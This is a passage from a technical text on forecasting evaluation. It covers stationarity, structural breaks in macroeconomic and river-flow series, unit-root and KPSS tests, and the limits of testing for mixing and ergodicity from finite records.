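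Calendar cycles break strict stationarity even when the yearly pattern stays the same. A snow-fed river such as the Colorado carries far more water in June than in January, so shifting the dates by five months changes the distribution. Drawing the starting month at random would restore stationarity mathematically, as the random phase did for the sine wave, but a forecaster knows the starting month. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, call such a process cyclostationary and point out that it is stationary at aggregate scales, such as annual totals.

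Wars, policies and pandemics cause structural breaks, dates at which the parameters of the process change. UK real wages jumped in 1940, which Hendry and Pretis attribute to the need for new workers to replace army recruits. The pandemic caused a larger break. *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, by Jennifer Castle and David Hendry for the Economics Observatory, fits a first-order autoregression to monthly UK GDP from 2017 to 2019 and uses it to forecast 2020. Output during the lockdowns fell far outside the model's 95 per cent intervals. Government policy then changed the relation between GDP and unemployment. Large falls in GDP usually bring heavy job losses, but this time UK unemployment rose much less because the furlough scheme protected jobs.

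*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares simple methods with neural networks that have learned from many other series and forecast new ones without refitting. Between early 2020 and the end of 2022, errors rose for all the methods, including the networks, and in some cases doubled. Two of the networks, Chronos and Moirai, held up best, but TimeGPT-1 did poorly.

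Volatility can change even when the average does not. Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, gives the standard deviation of annual US GDP growth as 2.0 percentage points in the 1960s, 2.7 in the 1970s, 2.6 in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. A forecaster who always predicted average growth would have had a mean squared error of roughly 7.3 in the 1970s and 2.3 in the last period. Stationary series can also have volatile spells, as the GARCH models of the previous section show, so the evidence against stationarity here is that the fall in volatility lasted. Two teams using different methods dated a break to the mid-1980s, although other economists saw a longer trend. Stock warned that the earlier turbulence could return if the calm was only a run of small shocks, and the largest US recession since the Second World War began three years later.

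Sometimes the way a series is measured changes. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares inflation forecasts with a US series that follows the price index for gross national product up to 1991 and afterwards the one for gross domestic product, which covers a slightly different set of goods. Castle and Hendry explain that statisticians publish the first output figures before all firms have reported and use rules to fill the gaps. After a shift in the economy, the old rules give the wrong values, so the measurement error changes at the same time as output.

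People also react to forecasts and to policies based on them. Rossi cites Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt their behaviour to policy, so a change of policy also changes the relations a forecaster estimated under the old one. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, may show a similar effect. Most models that had predicted it well, especially during the oil shock of the early 1970s, later predicted it less accurately than its historical average did. Rossi lists several possible reasons, including that forecasters weaken a pattern by exploiting it. Overfitting could also explain the decline.

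The distribution of a series changes when investors learn a new pattern or when a central bank adopts a new rule. Reactions to the series do not by themselves rule out stationarity. If investors had always exploited patterns in the same way, their trading would be part of an unchanging process.

### How often economic relations change

The best-known count comes from Stock and Watson's 1994 working paper, *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, which became a journal article in 1996. Stock and Watson used 76 monthly US series on output, employment, prices, interest rates, money and other subjects, most running from January 1959 to December 1993. They checked each series for changes of definition and converted most to changes or growth rates, so steady growth does not explain the results. They then fitted an autoregression with six lags to each series.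 For each of the 5,700 ordered pairs of series, they also added six lags of one series to the other's autoregression. In every case they tested the null hypothesis that the coefficients were constant.

The Quandt likelihood ratio test measures the evidence that the coefficients differ before and after each possible break date in the middle 70 per cent of the sample, and takes the largest value. It rejected constancy at the 5 per cent level for half of the 76 series, including every interest-rate and inflation series. Chance alone would give about four rejections. Nyblom's test, which is designed to detect drifting coefficients, rejected constancy for only 20 per cent of the series, and tests based on accumulated forecast errors rejected it for few of them.

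At the 10 per cent level, one version of Nyblom's test rejected constancy in more than 70 per cent of the 5,700 pairs, and the Quandt test did so in about 60 per cent. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81, and at the edges of the range searched. The pairs all come from the same 76 series, so they provide much less evidence than 5,700 separate cases would. *Evidence on structural instability in macroeconomic time series relations* (1996), the journal version, concludes more cautiously that there is substantial instability in "a significant fraction" of the models.

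The tests also check much less than strict stationarity. Stock later applied the Quandt test to ten quarterly US series from 1959 to 2002, and six showed a break at the 5 per cent level, including inflation, employment and two interest rates. GDP growth had a p-value of 0.98, even though its standard deviation fell from 2.7 to 1.5. Its autoregressive coefficients may well have stayed constant while its variance almost certainly changed.

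Newer studies also find breaks, though the number depends on the method. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025), a guide to change-point tests, describes a large body of evidence for parameter change in macroeconomic models. *Detecting multiple change points in linear models with heteroscedasticity* (2025) examines three regressions that predict US series from a factor summarising 134 economic indicators. All three regressions changed around the recovery from the 2008 recession, and those for GDP growth and employment changed again around the pandemic.

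By contrast, *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models* (2025) relates output to oil prices and gets mixed results from a robust test where a standard test usually finds instability, so the usual tests may overstate how often relations break. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses a search algorithm on Canadian data and finds two breaks in unemployment (May 2017 and January 2024) and two in inflation (February 2021 and January 2024). However, a test on the accumulated errors of a first-order autoregression does not reject stable parameters for either series. These results may be compatible, because an autoregression can follow a change in level through its lagged value and so make few unusual errors.

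### Breaks in the series and breaks in the errors

Breaks matter in evaluation because they can change a forecaster's errors. Rossi argues that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for the errors to change. Suppose demand depends on temperature through a fixed coefficient and the forecaster ignores temperature. If temperature becomes more variable, the errors grow even though the coefficient has not changed.

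A break can also leave forecast errors almost unchanged. *SynForecast* (2026) describes an experiment on panels of 300 artificial monthly series with 144 observations each. Each panel had a twin, identical except for one level shift of about three times the typical standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 observations of both versions. Repeating the values from a year earlier worked equally well on both unless the shift fell within the last year before the forecast. A neural network that reads only the latest 18 values was almost unaffected by shifts before that window but did much worse after one inside it. An exponential-smoothing method fitted to the whole history was slightly less accurate when the shift came six or more months before the forecast.

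In practice, a forecasting method can lose its advantage completely. Stock reports how well the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicted US GDP growth a year ahead. The mean squared error of this forecast was 0.48 times that of a plain autoregression from 1971 to 1984, but 2.51 times as large from 1985 to 1999. An evaluator who stopped in 1984 would have chosen the method that, of the six Stock compared, did worst over the next fifteen years.

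Knowing that a series is unstable does not easily lead to better forecasts. Stock and Watson compared sixteen models on forecasts from January 1979 onwards. In 57 per cent of the 5,700 pairs of series, the best forecast came from a model that kept its coefficients fixed or re-estimated them on all the data so far. Two-series models that let the coefficients drift were best in only 10 per cent of pairs.

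### Does forecast failure prove that a series is not stationary?

In December 2021 the European Central Bank forecast eurozone inflation of 3.2 per cent for the end of 2022, but it was 9.2 per cent. After the financial crisis, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly forecast that productivity would return to its pre-2008 growth rate, but it did not. Castle and Hendry attribute such failures mainly to location shifts, in which the average value of a series changes unexpectedly, and to similar shifts of trend. A model that omits important variables can still forecast well until one of them shifts. After the average of a series shifts, even a good model can fail if its forecasts keep returning to the old average.

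Hendry and Pretis treat repeated forecast failure as confirmation that many series are not stationary. They reason that almost any forecasting method would rarely fail on a stationary process.

A strictly stationary series can also shift in level and make forecasts fail. Consider a process whose level is either 0 or 5 and switches with probability 1/200 at each step, with independent standard normal noise added to the level. If the starting level is equally likely to be 0 or 5, the process is strictly stationary and mixes exponentially fast. But 61 per cent of records of 100 observations contain no switch. A forecaster who sees 100 values scattered around 0 will give intervals of about ±2. After the next switch, the errors will be about 5 until the level switches back, which takes 200 steps on average. The failure shows that the forecaster's model was wrong, but the mistake may have been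 about how often the level switches rather than about whether the series is stationary.

### The dispute over "Stationarity is dead"

Hydrologists have argued about this ambiguity at length because dams and flood defences last for decades. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) wrote that water systems are designed on the assumption that nature fluctuates "within an unchanging envelope of variability". Engineers assume that the distribution of annual river flow or flood peaks is constant, or repeats every year, and estimate it from the instrument record. Milly and colleagues declared that climate change had made this assumption untenable as a default. They criticised planners who had been slow to respond because they thought climate projections too vague. At the time, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure.

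Koutsoyiannis and Montanari counted 1,350 papers that contained the phrase by March 2014. In their 2015 reply, they started from the premise that probability distributions belong to models. A river is always changing, but only a model of it can be stationary or non-stationary. A hydrologist chooses which kind of model to use, and the record alone cannot determine that choice.

They then argue that a non-stationary model's distribution must depend on the date, so at least one of its moments (a mean, variance, covariance or similar average) must be a deterministic function of time. A modeller who claims non-stationarity should therefore derive that function by reasoning and check it against data not used to build the model. Known urban growth or a planned reservoir can meet this standard, but a pattern noticed in the record cannot.

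The synthetic series from the first section jumps twice although its process is stationary. Separate models for its three stretches would not predict when the next jump will come. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would forecast a short horizon from the current local average with a reduced variance, and a long horizon from the overall average and the overall variance. Treating past jumps as explained makes the future look too certain. In the two-level process above, the standard deviation is 1 around a known level, but 2.7 over a long horizon, when the level is unknown.

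Montanari and Koutsoyiannis also object on statistical grounds that a non-stationary model has more parameters, and estimating them increases the variance of its predictions. The model is worth using only if it reduces bias enough to compensate. If it relies on poor climate projections, the bias may increase as well.

In *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) accept much of this. They also define stationarity as a property of a stochastic process, and agree that any model needs a stationary random component and that extra parameters increase variance. They do not expect the record alone to identify the effects of climate change, and cite a 2015 article by Serinaldi and Kilsby, *Stationarity is undead*, on how difficult this is.

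Milly and colleagues argue from physics. Warmer air holds more water, and warming also changes snowpack, rainfall intensity and evaporation. These effects give reason to expect the distribution of river flow to change, even if natural variability still hides the change in the record. Because the effect of warming is growing, planners cannot assume it will stay negligible over the life of a dam. Milly and colleagues therefore stress the risk of missing a real trend.

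### Testing the two positions

A simple case puts numbers on both concerns. Suppose a river has 50 years of independent annual flood peaks with standard deviation σ, and an engineer wants the mean peak 30 years after the record ends. Under a constant mean, the estimate is the average of the record, with variance σ²/50 = 0.02σ². If the engineer fits a straight line instead, the variance at date t* is

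σ² [1/n + (t* - m)² / Σ(t - m)²],

where m is the middle of the record. With n = 50, m = 25.5 and t* = 80, this gives 0.31σ², about fifteen times as much. The objection about variance is therefore a serious one.

Ignoring a real trend also adds error. The two methods have the same expected squared error if the true mean changes by about half a standard deviation over the 50 years. A conventional 5 per cent test would detect a trend that size only about 17 per cent of the time. If the trend is twice as steep, the constant-mean estimate has an expected squared error of 1.16σ², compared with 0.31σ² for the line, and the test still misses the trend almost half the time. An engineer who waits for a significant trend will therefore often use the worse model. Fitting a line to every record isn't a full solution either, because it adds variance even where there is no trend.

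Koutsoyiannis and Montanari are right that a non-stationary process has some moment that is a deterministic function of time, but a modeller need not be able to predict which way the series will move. Let X_t = Dt + e_t, where D is drawn once, with mean zero and variance d², and the noise e_t has variance σ². The mean is zero at every date, so nobody can say in advance whether the series will rise or fall. The variance is σ² + d²t², which grows with t, so the process is non-stationary.

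Montanari and Koutsoyiannis claim that unpredictable changes in the statistics of a process lead to a stationary model. Their example replaces a constant mean with an independent draw at each date from one fixed distribution. The result is stationary because that distribution never changes. A change that accumulates, as warming does, is closer to Dt.

Their demand for validation on fresh data is also hard to meet here because, as Milly and colleagues point out, there is no other globe to experiment on, and engineers have to build before the effect is clear enough to measure. But the physical argument is much better at showing that the distribution will change than at showing how much it will change for a particular river. Milly and colleagues acknowledge that climate models disagree widely and say they have not found a replacement for stationarity.

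One of their replies is less convincing. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend a stationary model with larger uncertainty when no credible prediction exists. Milly and colleagues take this to mean that the variance increases from the past to the future, which would make the process non-stationary. But the variance need not increase, because a stationary process with long swings can have a large variance at every date and still produce a 50-year record that varies little.

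Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's claim about ergodicity, which the first section accepted for someone forecasting the same series, has a weaker basis than they suggest. They cite a theorem that a deterministic system has a stationary density if and only if it is ergodic. This is false as worded. In a system that never moves, every density is stationary, but the system is not ergodic because each trajectory's time average depends on where it starts. A correct version requires the stationary density to be unique, along with a technical condition.

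Even where the claim holds, it may not help much with a short record. The two-level process is ergodic, but the average of 100 observations will usually be close to 0 or 5 rather than the true mean of 2.5.

Inference from one series requires something that stays constant, which can be a slope or the distribution of the residuals. If a series is a straight line plus independent noise, for example, a statistician can estimate the slope from one record and then study the residuals, which are stationary. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis therefore go too far when they say that without stationarity there is no ergodicity, and that this "forbids inference from data". They themselves describe non-stationary models as leaving stationary residuals when the fit is good.

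### What "rarely satisfied" can mean

Stationarity is a property of a model, and both stationary and non-stationary models can fit the same record, so "rarely satisfied" cannot describe a measured frequency. Stock and Watson's figure of 50 per cent is the share of series for which one test rejected constant coefficients. It does not mean that the other half were strictly stationary.

The claim that real series are rarely strictly stationary makes sense as a judgement about which models are credible given everything known about a series. Wages grow over time and the monthly flow of a snow-fed river varies with the season, so a strictly stationary model of either is untenable for a forecaster who knows the date. For growth rates of economic series over several decades, policy changes and break tests make it very hard to believe that every joint distribution stays constant, although a stationary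 model with rare shifts may fit the record. For annual river flow, the case against stationarity rests more on physics than on the record, and the size of the change remains uncertain.

The evaluator asks a narrower question, whether the distribution of one forecaster's losses stays the same, as it does for a "no change" forecast of a random walk. That distribution changed for the interest-rate forecast of US GDP growth, even though the Quandt test detected no break in the autoregression for GDP growth itself.

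## What tests for stationarity and mixing can and cannot show

A series can have a structural break when a forecaster's losses do not, and vice versa, so an evaluator can usefully run most of the following checks on both the series and the losses.

### Comparing sub-periods

The simplest check is to cut the record into stretches, plot each one, and compare their means, spreads, histograms and correlations between neighbouring values. A plot often shows a trend, a change in spread or a faulty sensor that a formal test would miss. Judging how large a difference between stretches could arise by chance is harder.

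For 400 observations of the autoregression with φ = 0.8, scaled to have standard deviation 1, the difference between the averages of the two halves has a standard error of about 0.30, three times what it would be for independent values. An evaluator who overlooks the dependence and tests at the 5 per cent level will therefore report a changed mean in about half of such records, although the process is stationary. Koutsoyiannis (2008), in *On detectability of nonstationarity from data using statistical tools*, calls this one of the most common flaws in geophysical research.

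### The augmented Dickey-Fuller test

Economists often start with a test for a unit root, the feature that makes each shock to a random walk permanent. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test, which grew out of a 1979 paper by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, fits the regression

ΔX_t = c + ρX_(t-1) + g_1 ΔX_(t-1) + ... + g_p ΔX_(t-p) + e_t,

where ΔX_t is the change X_t - X_(t-1). The lagged changes account for short-run correlation. In a first-order autoregression, ρ equals φ - 1. The null hypothesis is a unit root (ρ = 0), and the alternative is that ρ is negative, so that the series tends to fall when it is above its mean.

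The test statistic is the estimate of ρ divided by its standard error. Under a unit root this ratio is usually negative and does not follow a normal distribution, so the 5 per cent critical value in a long record is -2.86 instead of the usual -1.64. If the regression also includes a linear trend, the critical value is -3.41.

The test has little power against a series that returns to its mean slowly. With φ = 0.98, a shock takes about 34 steps to lose half its effect, so 100 observations cover only about three half-lives. The true ρ is -0.02, and the usual approximation for the standard error of an estimated φ, √((1 - φ²)/n), is also 0.02, so the true coefficient is only one standard error below zero. Rejection requires almost three. (The estimate of ρ is biased downward, but so is the estimate for a random walk, and the critical value allows for this.) The test rejects the unit root in well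 under 10 per cent of such records, hardly more often than it would for a random walk. The true coefficient is 2.86 standard errors below zero only at about 810 observations.

Mistaking this series for a random walk matters more at longer forecast horizons. One step ahead, it means predicting X_t instead of 0.98X_t, which raises the mean squared error by about 1 per cent. At 100 steps ahead, it makes the prediction intervals twice as wide as they should be.

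### The KPSS test

Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin reversed the hypotheses in 1992. The null hypothesis of their test, known as KPSS, is that the series is stationary around a constant level, and the alternative is that it also contains a random walk. Let S_t be the sum of the first t deviations from the sample average. The statistic is

KPSS = Σ S_t² / (n²V),

where V is an estimate of the long-run variance. If the level wanders, the deviations keep the same sign for long stretches and the sums S_t become large. A value above 0.463 rejects stationarity at the 5 per cent level. A variant for series that are stationary around a linear trend has a critical value of 0.146.

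The result depends heavily on V. A common estimate adds up sample covariances to a maximum gap L, with weights that decline as the gap grows:

V = γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 - k/(L + 1)) γ(k), summing over k = 1, ..., L.

With φ = 0.98, the true long-run variance is 99γ(0). With L = 4, the estimate would be only 4.8γ(0), about a twentieth of that, even if the covariances were known exactly. This makes the statistic far too large, so the test often rejects stationarity for a stationary series. A larger L reduces these false rejections but makes a random walk harder to detect.

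Evaluators often run both tests because their null hypotheses are opposites:

| ADF | KPSS | Usual reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects unit root | Does not reject stationarity | Stationary around a constant level | A change in variance or in correlations |
| Does not reject | Rejects | Unit root | A break, or slow return to the mean |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little evidence | A short or noisy record of either kind |
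| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple model fits | Long memory, a break, or a poor choice of L or p |

With φ = 0.98 and 100 observations, the second row is a common result, so the usual reading would be wrong.

Neither test checks for strict stationarity. Shen and Wirjanto point out that the unit-root concept belongs to linear autoregressive models whose noise has finite variance, which makes these tests poorly suited to assessing stationarity in general. Suppose a series consists of independent normal draws with mean zero, and the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2 halfway through. The ADF test decisively rejects a unit root, and the KPSS test usually does not reject stationarity because the mean stays constant. But the mean squared error of always predicting zero rises from 1 to 4.

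### Breaks that resemble unit roots, and long memory that resembles breaks

Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that a single break can make a series look as if it has a unit root. Suppose a series consists of independent noise with variance 1 around a level of 0 in the first half and 5 in the second. A regression with a single constant cannot represent the shift, so past values get large coefficients because they indicate the current level. With one lag, the fitted coefficient is about 6.25/7.25, or 0.86. With five lags, the coefficients add up to about 0.97, which makes ρ about -0.03. With 100 observations, this is less than one standard error below zero, so the ADF test will usually fail to reject a unit root even though the noise around the level is independent.

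In 1982, Nelson and Plosser could not reject a unit root in 13 of 14 long annual US series. Perron allowed for a break at the Great Crash of 1929 and rejected a unit root in 11 of the 14. His method treated the break date as known in advance, but he had chosen it knowing the history. In 1992, Zivot and Andrews estimated the date from the data, using critical values that allowed for the search, and found less evidence against unit roots in many of the series than Perron had.

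A stationary series with long memory can appear to have a break because its correlations fade slowly, so it can stay above or below its mean for much of a record. For example, consider a stationary Gaussian process with variance 1 in which the sum of n values has variance n^1.8. In a record of 1,000 observations, the difference between the averages of the two halves has a standard deviation of 0.39, compared with 0.06 for independent data. A test that assumes independence would reject a constant mean in about 75 per cent of records. Corrections for short-range dependence only partly fix this because they estimate a long-run variance, which is infinite here.

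Hydrologists describe such processes by the Hurst exponent, which is half the power of n in the variance of the sum. In this example the exponent is 0.9. Koutsoyiannis warns against concluding that a series is non-stationary from an estimated exponent above 1. The true exponent of a stationary process with finite variance cannot exceed 1, but an estimate of it can.

### Tests of the spectrum and the distribution

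Other tests look for changes that leave the level of a series unchanged. The spectrum of a series shows how much of its variance comes from slow cycles and how much from fast ones. Under weak stationarity, the spectrum stays the same over time because it is determined by the covariances, which do not change. In 1969, Priestley and Subba Rao proposed estimating the spectrum around different dates and testing whether it changes. Later versions by von Sachs and Neumann and by Nason use wavelets, which are waves of limited duration.

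In 2011, Dwivedi and Subba Rao took a different approach, writing the whole record as a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles within it. If the series is weakly stationary, the coefficients of different waves are nearly uncorrelated. If a cycle grows stronger partway through, several neighbouring waves are needed to reproduce the change, so their coefficients become correlated.

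A spectral test would detect a change in the correlation between neighbouring values from 0.8 to 0.5, even if the marginal distribution stayed the same. It would miss a series of independent draws that switched halfway from an exponential to a Poisson distribution, both with mean 1, because all the covariances stay the same.

Tests of the distribution can detect that second kind of change. Busetti and Harvey (2010) replace each observation with an indicator of whether it lies below a chosen quantile of the record, and apply a KPSS-type statistic to the indicators. In the example where the standard deviation doubles, the share of values above 2 rises from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent, so the mean of the indicators for that threshold changes even though the mean of the series does not. But a test based on indicators of single values cannot detect a change only in the dependence between dates.

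Shen and Wirjanto observe that researchers do not always distinguish tests of strict stationarity from tests of weak stationarity. An evaluator should therefore check which features a test compares, whatever it is called. Strict stationarity covers infinitely many features, and any finite set of tests leaves most of them unchecked.

### Why a finite record cannot refute stationarity

Any finite record could have come from a strictly stationary process. For example, the record 2, 3, 5, 9 could come from a process that repeats these four values in order forever, starting at one of the four positions chosen with equal probability. Shifting the process one step later moves each starting position to the next and the last to the first, so the four are still equally likely. All joint distributions therefore stay the same after a shift, which makes the process strictly stationary. Its first four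 values are 2, 3, 5, 9 with probability 1/4. The same construction reproduces any record of n values with probability at least 1/n.

That probability is small in a long record, and a 5 per cent test may reject records that rare. But some stationary processes produce records that look non-stationary nearly all the time. Suppose a series starts at a random point in a cycle in which it rises by one unit at each step for a million steps, then drops back to its lowest value and repeats. The series is strictly stationary, yet 99.99 per cent of its records of 100 observations are straight rising lines. A test that rejects stationarity whenever it finds such a line would almost always wrongly reject it for this process.

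The two-level process from the previous section raises the same problem, because about 30 per cent of its 100-observation records contain exactly one switch. A test that rejects stationarity whenever a record contains one clear shift therefore cannot have a 5 per cent error rate for all stationary processes. Achieving that rate requires a further restriction on the processes, such as a limit on how long the swings last relative to the record.

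The alternative hypothesis needs restricting too. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, explains that nobody can test a hypothesis against "anything else", because "anything else" includes a distribution that produces exactly the observed data with certainty. If the data are 2, 3, 5, 9, for example, a non-stationary process that always begins with those values fits them perfectly, so the data cannot confirm stationarity either.

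### Which infinite paths count as stationary

Shen and Wirjanto ask what an evaluator could conclude from an infinite record. They define a set of paths that count as stationary by three conditions:

- If a pattern of consecutive values, each within a given open interval, occurs once, it must recur with a positive long-run frequency.
- The values must not escape to infinity. The long-run share that lies between -K and K must approach 1 as K grows.
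- The process whose probabilities equal the path's long-run frequencies must be ergodic. Roughly, long pieces that together make up a fixed share of the path must have the same frequencies as the whole.

Shen and Wirjanto prove that a stationary process produces, with probability one, a path in a particular set. The set includes constant paths and sine waves, but not strictly increasing paths or paths with one peak that they never approach again. They also show that every path in the set does as well as possible on any stationarity test that meets some mild conditions, so no such test gives grounds for rejecting it.

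These conditions concern only long-run frequencies, so a finite record cannot show whether they hold. Any record can be extended to a path that meets them by repeating it forever, or to one that violates them by adding a line that rises forever.

The definition also does not account for the calendar. A series made of a fixed monthly pattern plus independent noise meets all three conditions because the pattern keeps recurring, but it is not stationary for a forecaster who knows the month.

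### Why mixing cannot be verified

Mixing is harder to check than stationarity because it concerns every pair of past and future events, however far apart in time. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients*, complained that the literature on statistical learning for time series never tested its mixing assumptions and had no method for estimating the rates. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011) adds that results which assume the coefficients are known therefore can't be used on real data. Even for standard models such as ARMA, theory gives the rate at which the coefficients decay only up to unknown constants.

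McDonald and his colleagues responded with an estimator based on histograms. In the simplest version, the evaluator divides the range of the series into bins and counts how often each pair of bins occurs a given number of steps apart. To estimate the dependence at that gap, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between each pair's relative frequency and the product of the two bins' separate frequencies, adds up these differences, and halves the total. The full method uses blocks of several values instead of single values.

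*Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* applies the method to IBM's daily share returns from 1962 to 2011. The estimate of beta(8) is 0.017, and the best estimate at every longer gap is zero, which McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish presume is too low. The volatility model they fit to the same returns supports this, because its autoregressive coefficient is 0.996. A shock to volatility therefore takes about 173 trading days to lose half its effect, so some dependence must remain after eight days. They state in a footnote that their estimates and bounds apply only if the process is beta-mixing, "an assumption that cannot be verified".

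The two-state machine from earlier shows why. Suppose it now switches between running and stopped with probability 0.001 a day instead of 0.1. The chain is beta-mixing, but slowly, with beta(100) equal to 0.41. About 91 per cent of its 100-day records contain no switch. In those records the histogram has one occupied bin, so the estimated dependence is zero. A second machine has its state set at random on the first day and never changes. Its records are also constant, but it never mixes, and its beta(n) is 1/2 at every gap.

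A better test cannot solve this problem. Suppose a test concludes "not mixing" with probability 0.8 on 100-day records from the machine that never switches. If another machine switches with a small enough probability, its records are almost always the same, so the test also concludes "not mixing" with probability close to 0.8. This is a false alarm, because a machine that can switch, however rarely, does mix. Loh (2024) proves a more general result in *Approximation with ergodic processes and testability*. Among all stationary series, no test of mixing or of ergodicity has more power than its false-alarm rate, however long the record is and even if the evaluator has many independent copies of it.

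Loh's definition of mixing is weaker than alpha-mixing, but the machine example applies to alpha- and beta-mixing as well. His theorem also covers tests whose null hypothesis is that the series is not ergodic, so a test cannot confirm ergodicity either. Tests that assume the series is a Markov chain can do better because this assumption excludes most of the processes that cause the difficulty, but the evaluator then has to justify it.

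### What longer records can settle

Some hypotheses can be tested assuming only stationarity and ergodicity. In *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes*, Ryabko (2009) considers series with finitely many possible values and requires the test's false-alarm rate to stay at or below a chosen level at every sample size. If the hypothesis is false, the test must also, with probability one, make only finitely many errors as the sample grows.

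Such a test exists if and only if the hypothesis meets the following condition. If members of the hypothesis can approximate a stationary process arbitrarily well on finite stretches, then the ergodic components of that process must belong to the hypothesis with probability one. The hypothesis that the series is a Markov chain of order at most k meets this condition for any fixed k. Setting k = 0 gives the hypothesis that the observations are independent and identically distributed.

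The hypothesis that the series is mixing fails the condition. Machines that switch each day with probability 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all mixing, and they approach a machine that switches every day. That machine is ergodic, so its only ergodic component is itself, but it is not mixing.

Ryabko's 2019 book reports another negative result. Given samples from two stationary ergodic processes, no method can reliably decide whether the processes are the same, however long the samples are. A test for a structural break that compares values before and after the suspected break therefore needs stronger assumptions, usually about how fast averages converge.

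Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, show that the amount of dependence can still be estimated from one path. They estimate the sum of alpha(n) over all gaps n by comparing the frequencies of past and future patterns, using finer bins and longer patterns as the record grows. If the process is stationary and ergodic, the estimate converges to the true sum, or grows without limit if the sum is infinite. The same result holds for beta(n). Estimating a single coefficient, such as alpha(10), also requires the sum to be finite. With that extra assumption, they can test whether all the coefficients lie below a given curve. Nobel had earlier tested for polynomial rates of decay in mixing conditions based on covariances.

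Khaleghi and Lugosi do not contradict Loh. They assume ergodicity, which excludes the machine that never switches, and their guarantees apply only as the record grows without limit. For the machine that switches with probability 0.001, the sum of alpha(n) is about 125, but nothing in a 100-day record without a switch would show this. A finite sum is a stronger property than mixing. If alpha(n) falls like 1/n, the process mixes but the sum is infinite, so the estimate diverges, as it would for a process that does not mix.

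Khaleghi and Lugosi also say that they could not verify some of the main claims in McDonald and colleagues' papers because the presentation was imprecise, and that those papers rely on an unstated assumption of smooth densities. The histogram estimates for IBM are therefore better read as rough descriptions than as established rates.

To check whether a candidate input is unrelated to the series being forecast, an evaluator needs a test of whether two series are independent. Ryabko (2017), in *Independence clustering (without a matrix)*, noted that no such test with a fixed false-alarm rate exists for stationary ergodic series. This left open whether a test could succeed if its false-alarm rate only had to vanish eventually. Yao (2026), in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable*, proves that no test can. If a test eventually detects every kind of dependence, there is some independent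 pair of series for which its false-alarm rate keeps returning to about one half or higher.

Yao's proof uses pairs of independent series that can look perfectly dependent in short records. In one such pair, each series alternates between 0 and 1, except that one repeats a 0 once every 1,009 steps and the other once every 1,013 steps. In about 81 per cent of records of 100 observations, neither repeat appears, so the two series always agree or always disagree. A longer record would include the repeats and break this pattern. Yao combines infinitely many such pairs with ever longer periods, so no record is long enough to include the repeats from every pair.

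In *Weak but Not Strong Asymptotic Testability*, Yao (2026) distinguishes tests whose probability of error tends to zero from tests that eventually settle permanently on the right answer. Suppose a test run on n observations is wrong with probability 1/n, independently at each n. Its probability of error tends to zero, but it is certain to be wrong infinitely often because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. Yao constructs two families of stationary ergodic processes that some test can tell apart with an error probability that tends to zero. But for every test, there is some process in these families on which it may never settle permanently on the right answer. This disproves part of a conjecture by Ryabko.

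An evaluator who reruns a test every month cannot assume that its conclusion will eventually stop changing just because its error probability approaches zero. However, the families are artificial, and the result does not show that ordinary tests keep changing their conclusions.

### What an evaluator can report

An honest report gives the test, its null hypothesis, the length of the record, the choices that affect the result, such as p and L, and what the test could have missed. For the 400 observations at the start of this section, the mean would have to shift by about 0.8 standard deviations between the two halves for a correct 5 per cent test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. If the observed difference is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3, the evaluator can report that there is no clear evidence of a shift and that the test could have missed even a fairly large one, but cannot conclude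 that the series is stationary.

After a rejection, the evaluator should name the restricted model that failed. For example, a KPSS rejection supports the conclusion that a constant level with short-range dependence does not fit the losses. Concluding that the process has changed requires further evidence, such as a known policy change or a replaced sensor, because a stationary process with long swings could have produced the same record.

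An evaluator's report should list mixing as an assumption and give the reason for believing it. The evaluator might write that the losses would mix exponentially fast if the fitted GARCH model were correct, and then show how much wider the error bars become if the dependence lasts twice as long as the model implies. An estimated coefficient of zero at a long gap is not sufficient reason to assume mixing, because the record may not contain the rare events that would reveal the dependence.

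## Weaker assumptions, and how to prepare a series to meet them

A forecaster who gives up strict stationarity has to assume that something else stays constant. Shalizi explains in *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters* (2011) that once someone has settled on a trend line, an adversary can reverse the trend without contradicting any of the earlier data. Prediction is therefore possible only if the forecaster rules out most of the ways a series could change.

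Under each assumption below, one part of the process stays constant, such as the deviations from a trend or the changes between dates. Most of the assumptions have a matching preparation, which transforms the data to leave mainly the constant part. Every preparation has a drawback, usually extra noise or lost information.

### Stationarity around a trend and after differencing

A series is trend-stationary if it is a fixed function of time plus a stationary process, for example

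X_t = a + bt + u_t,

where u_t is stationary. This suits an instrument whose readings drift upwards at a steady rate. Past deviations from the line have the same distribution as future ones, so a forecast is no less certain at long horizons, apart from any error in the estimated line. The preparation is detrending, which means fitting the line and subtracting it.

An error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further ahead one forecasts. In the earlier river example, fitting a line to 50 flood peaks and extending it 30 years gave an estimate with fifteen times the variance of a plain average. Curves are riskier still, and *Stationarity* warns that a cubic trend can fit past data closely and then stray far from later values.

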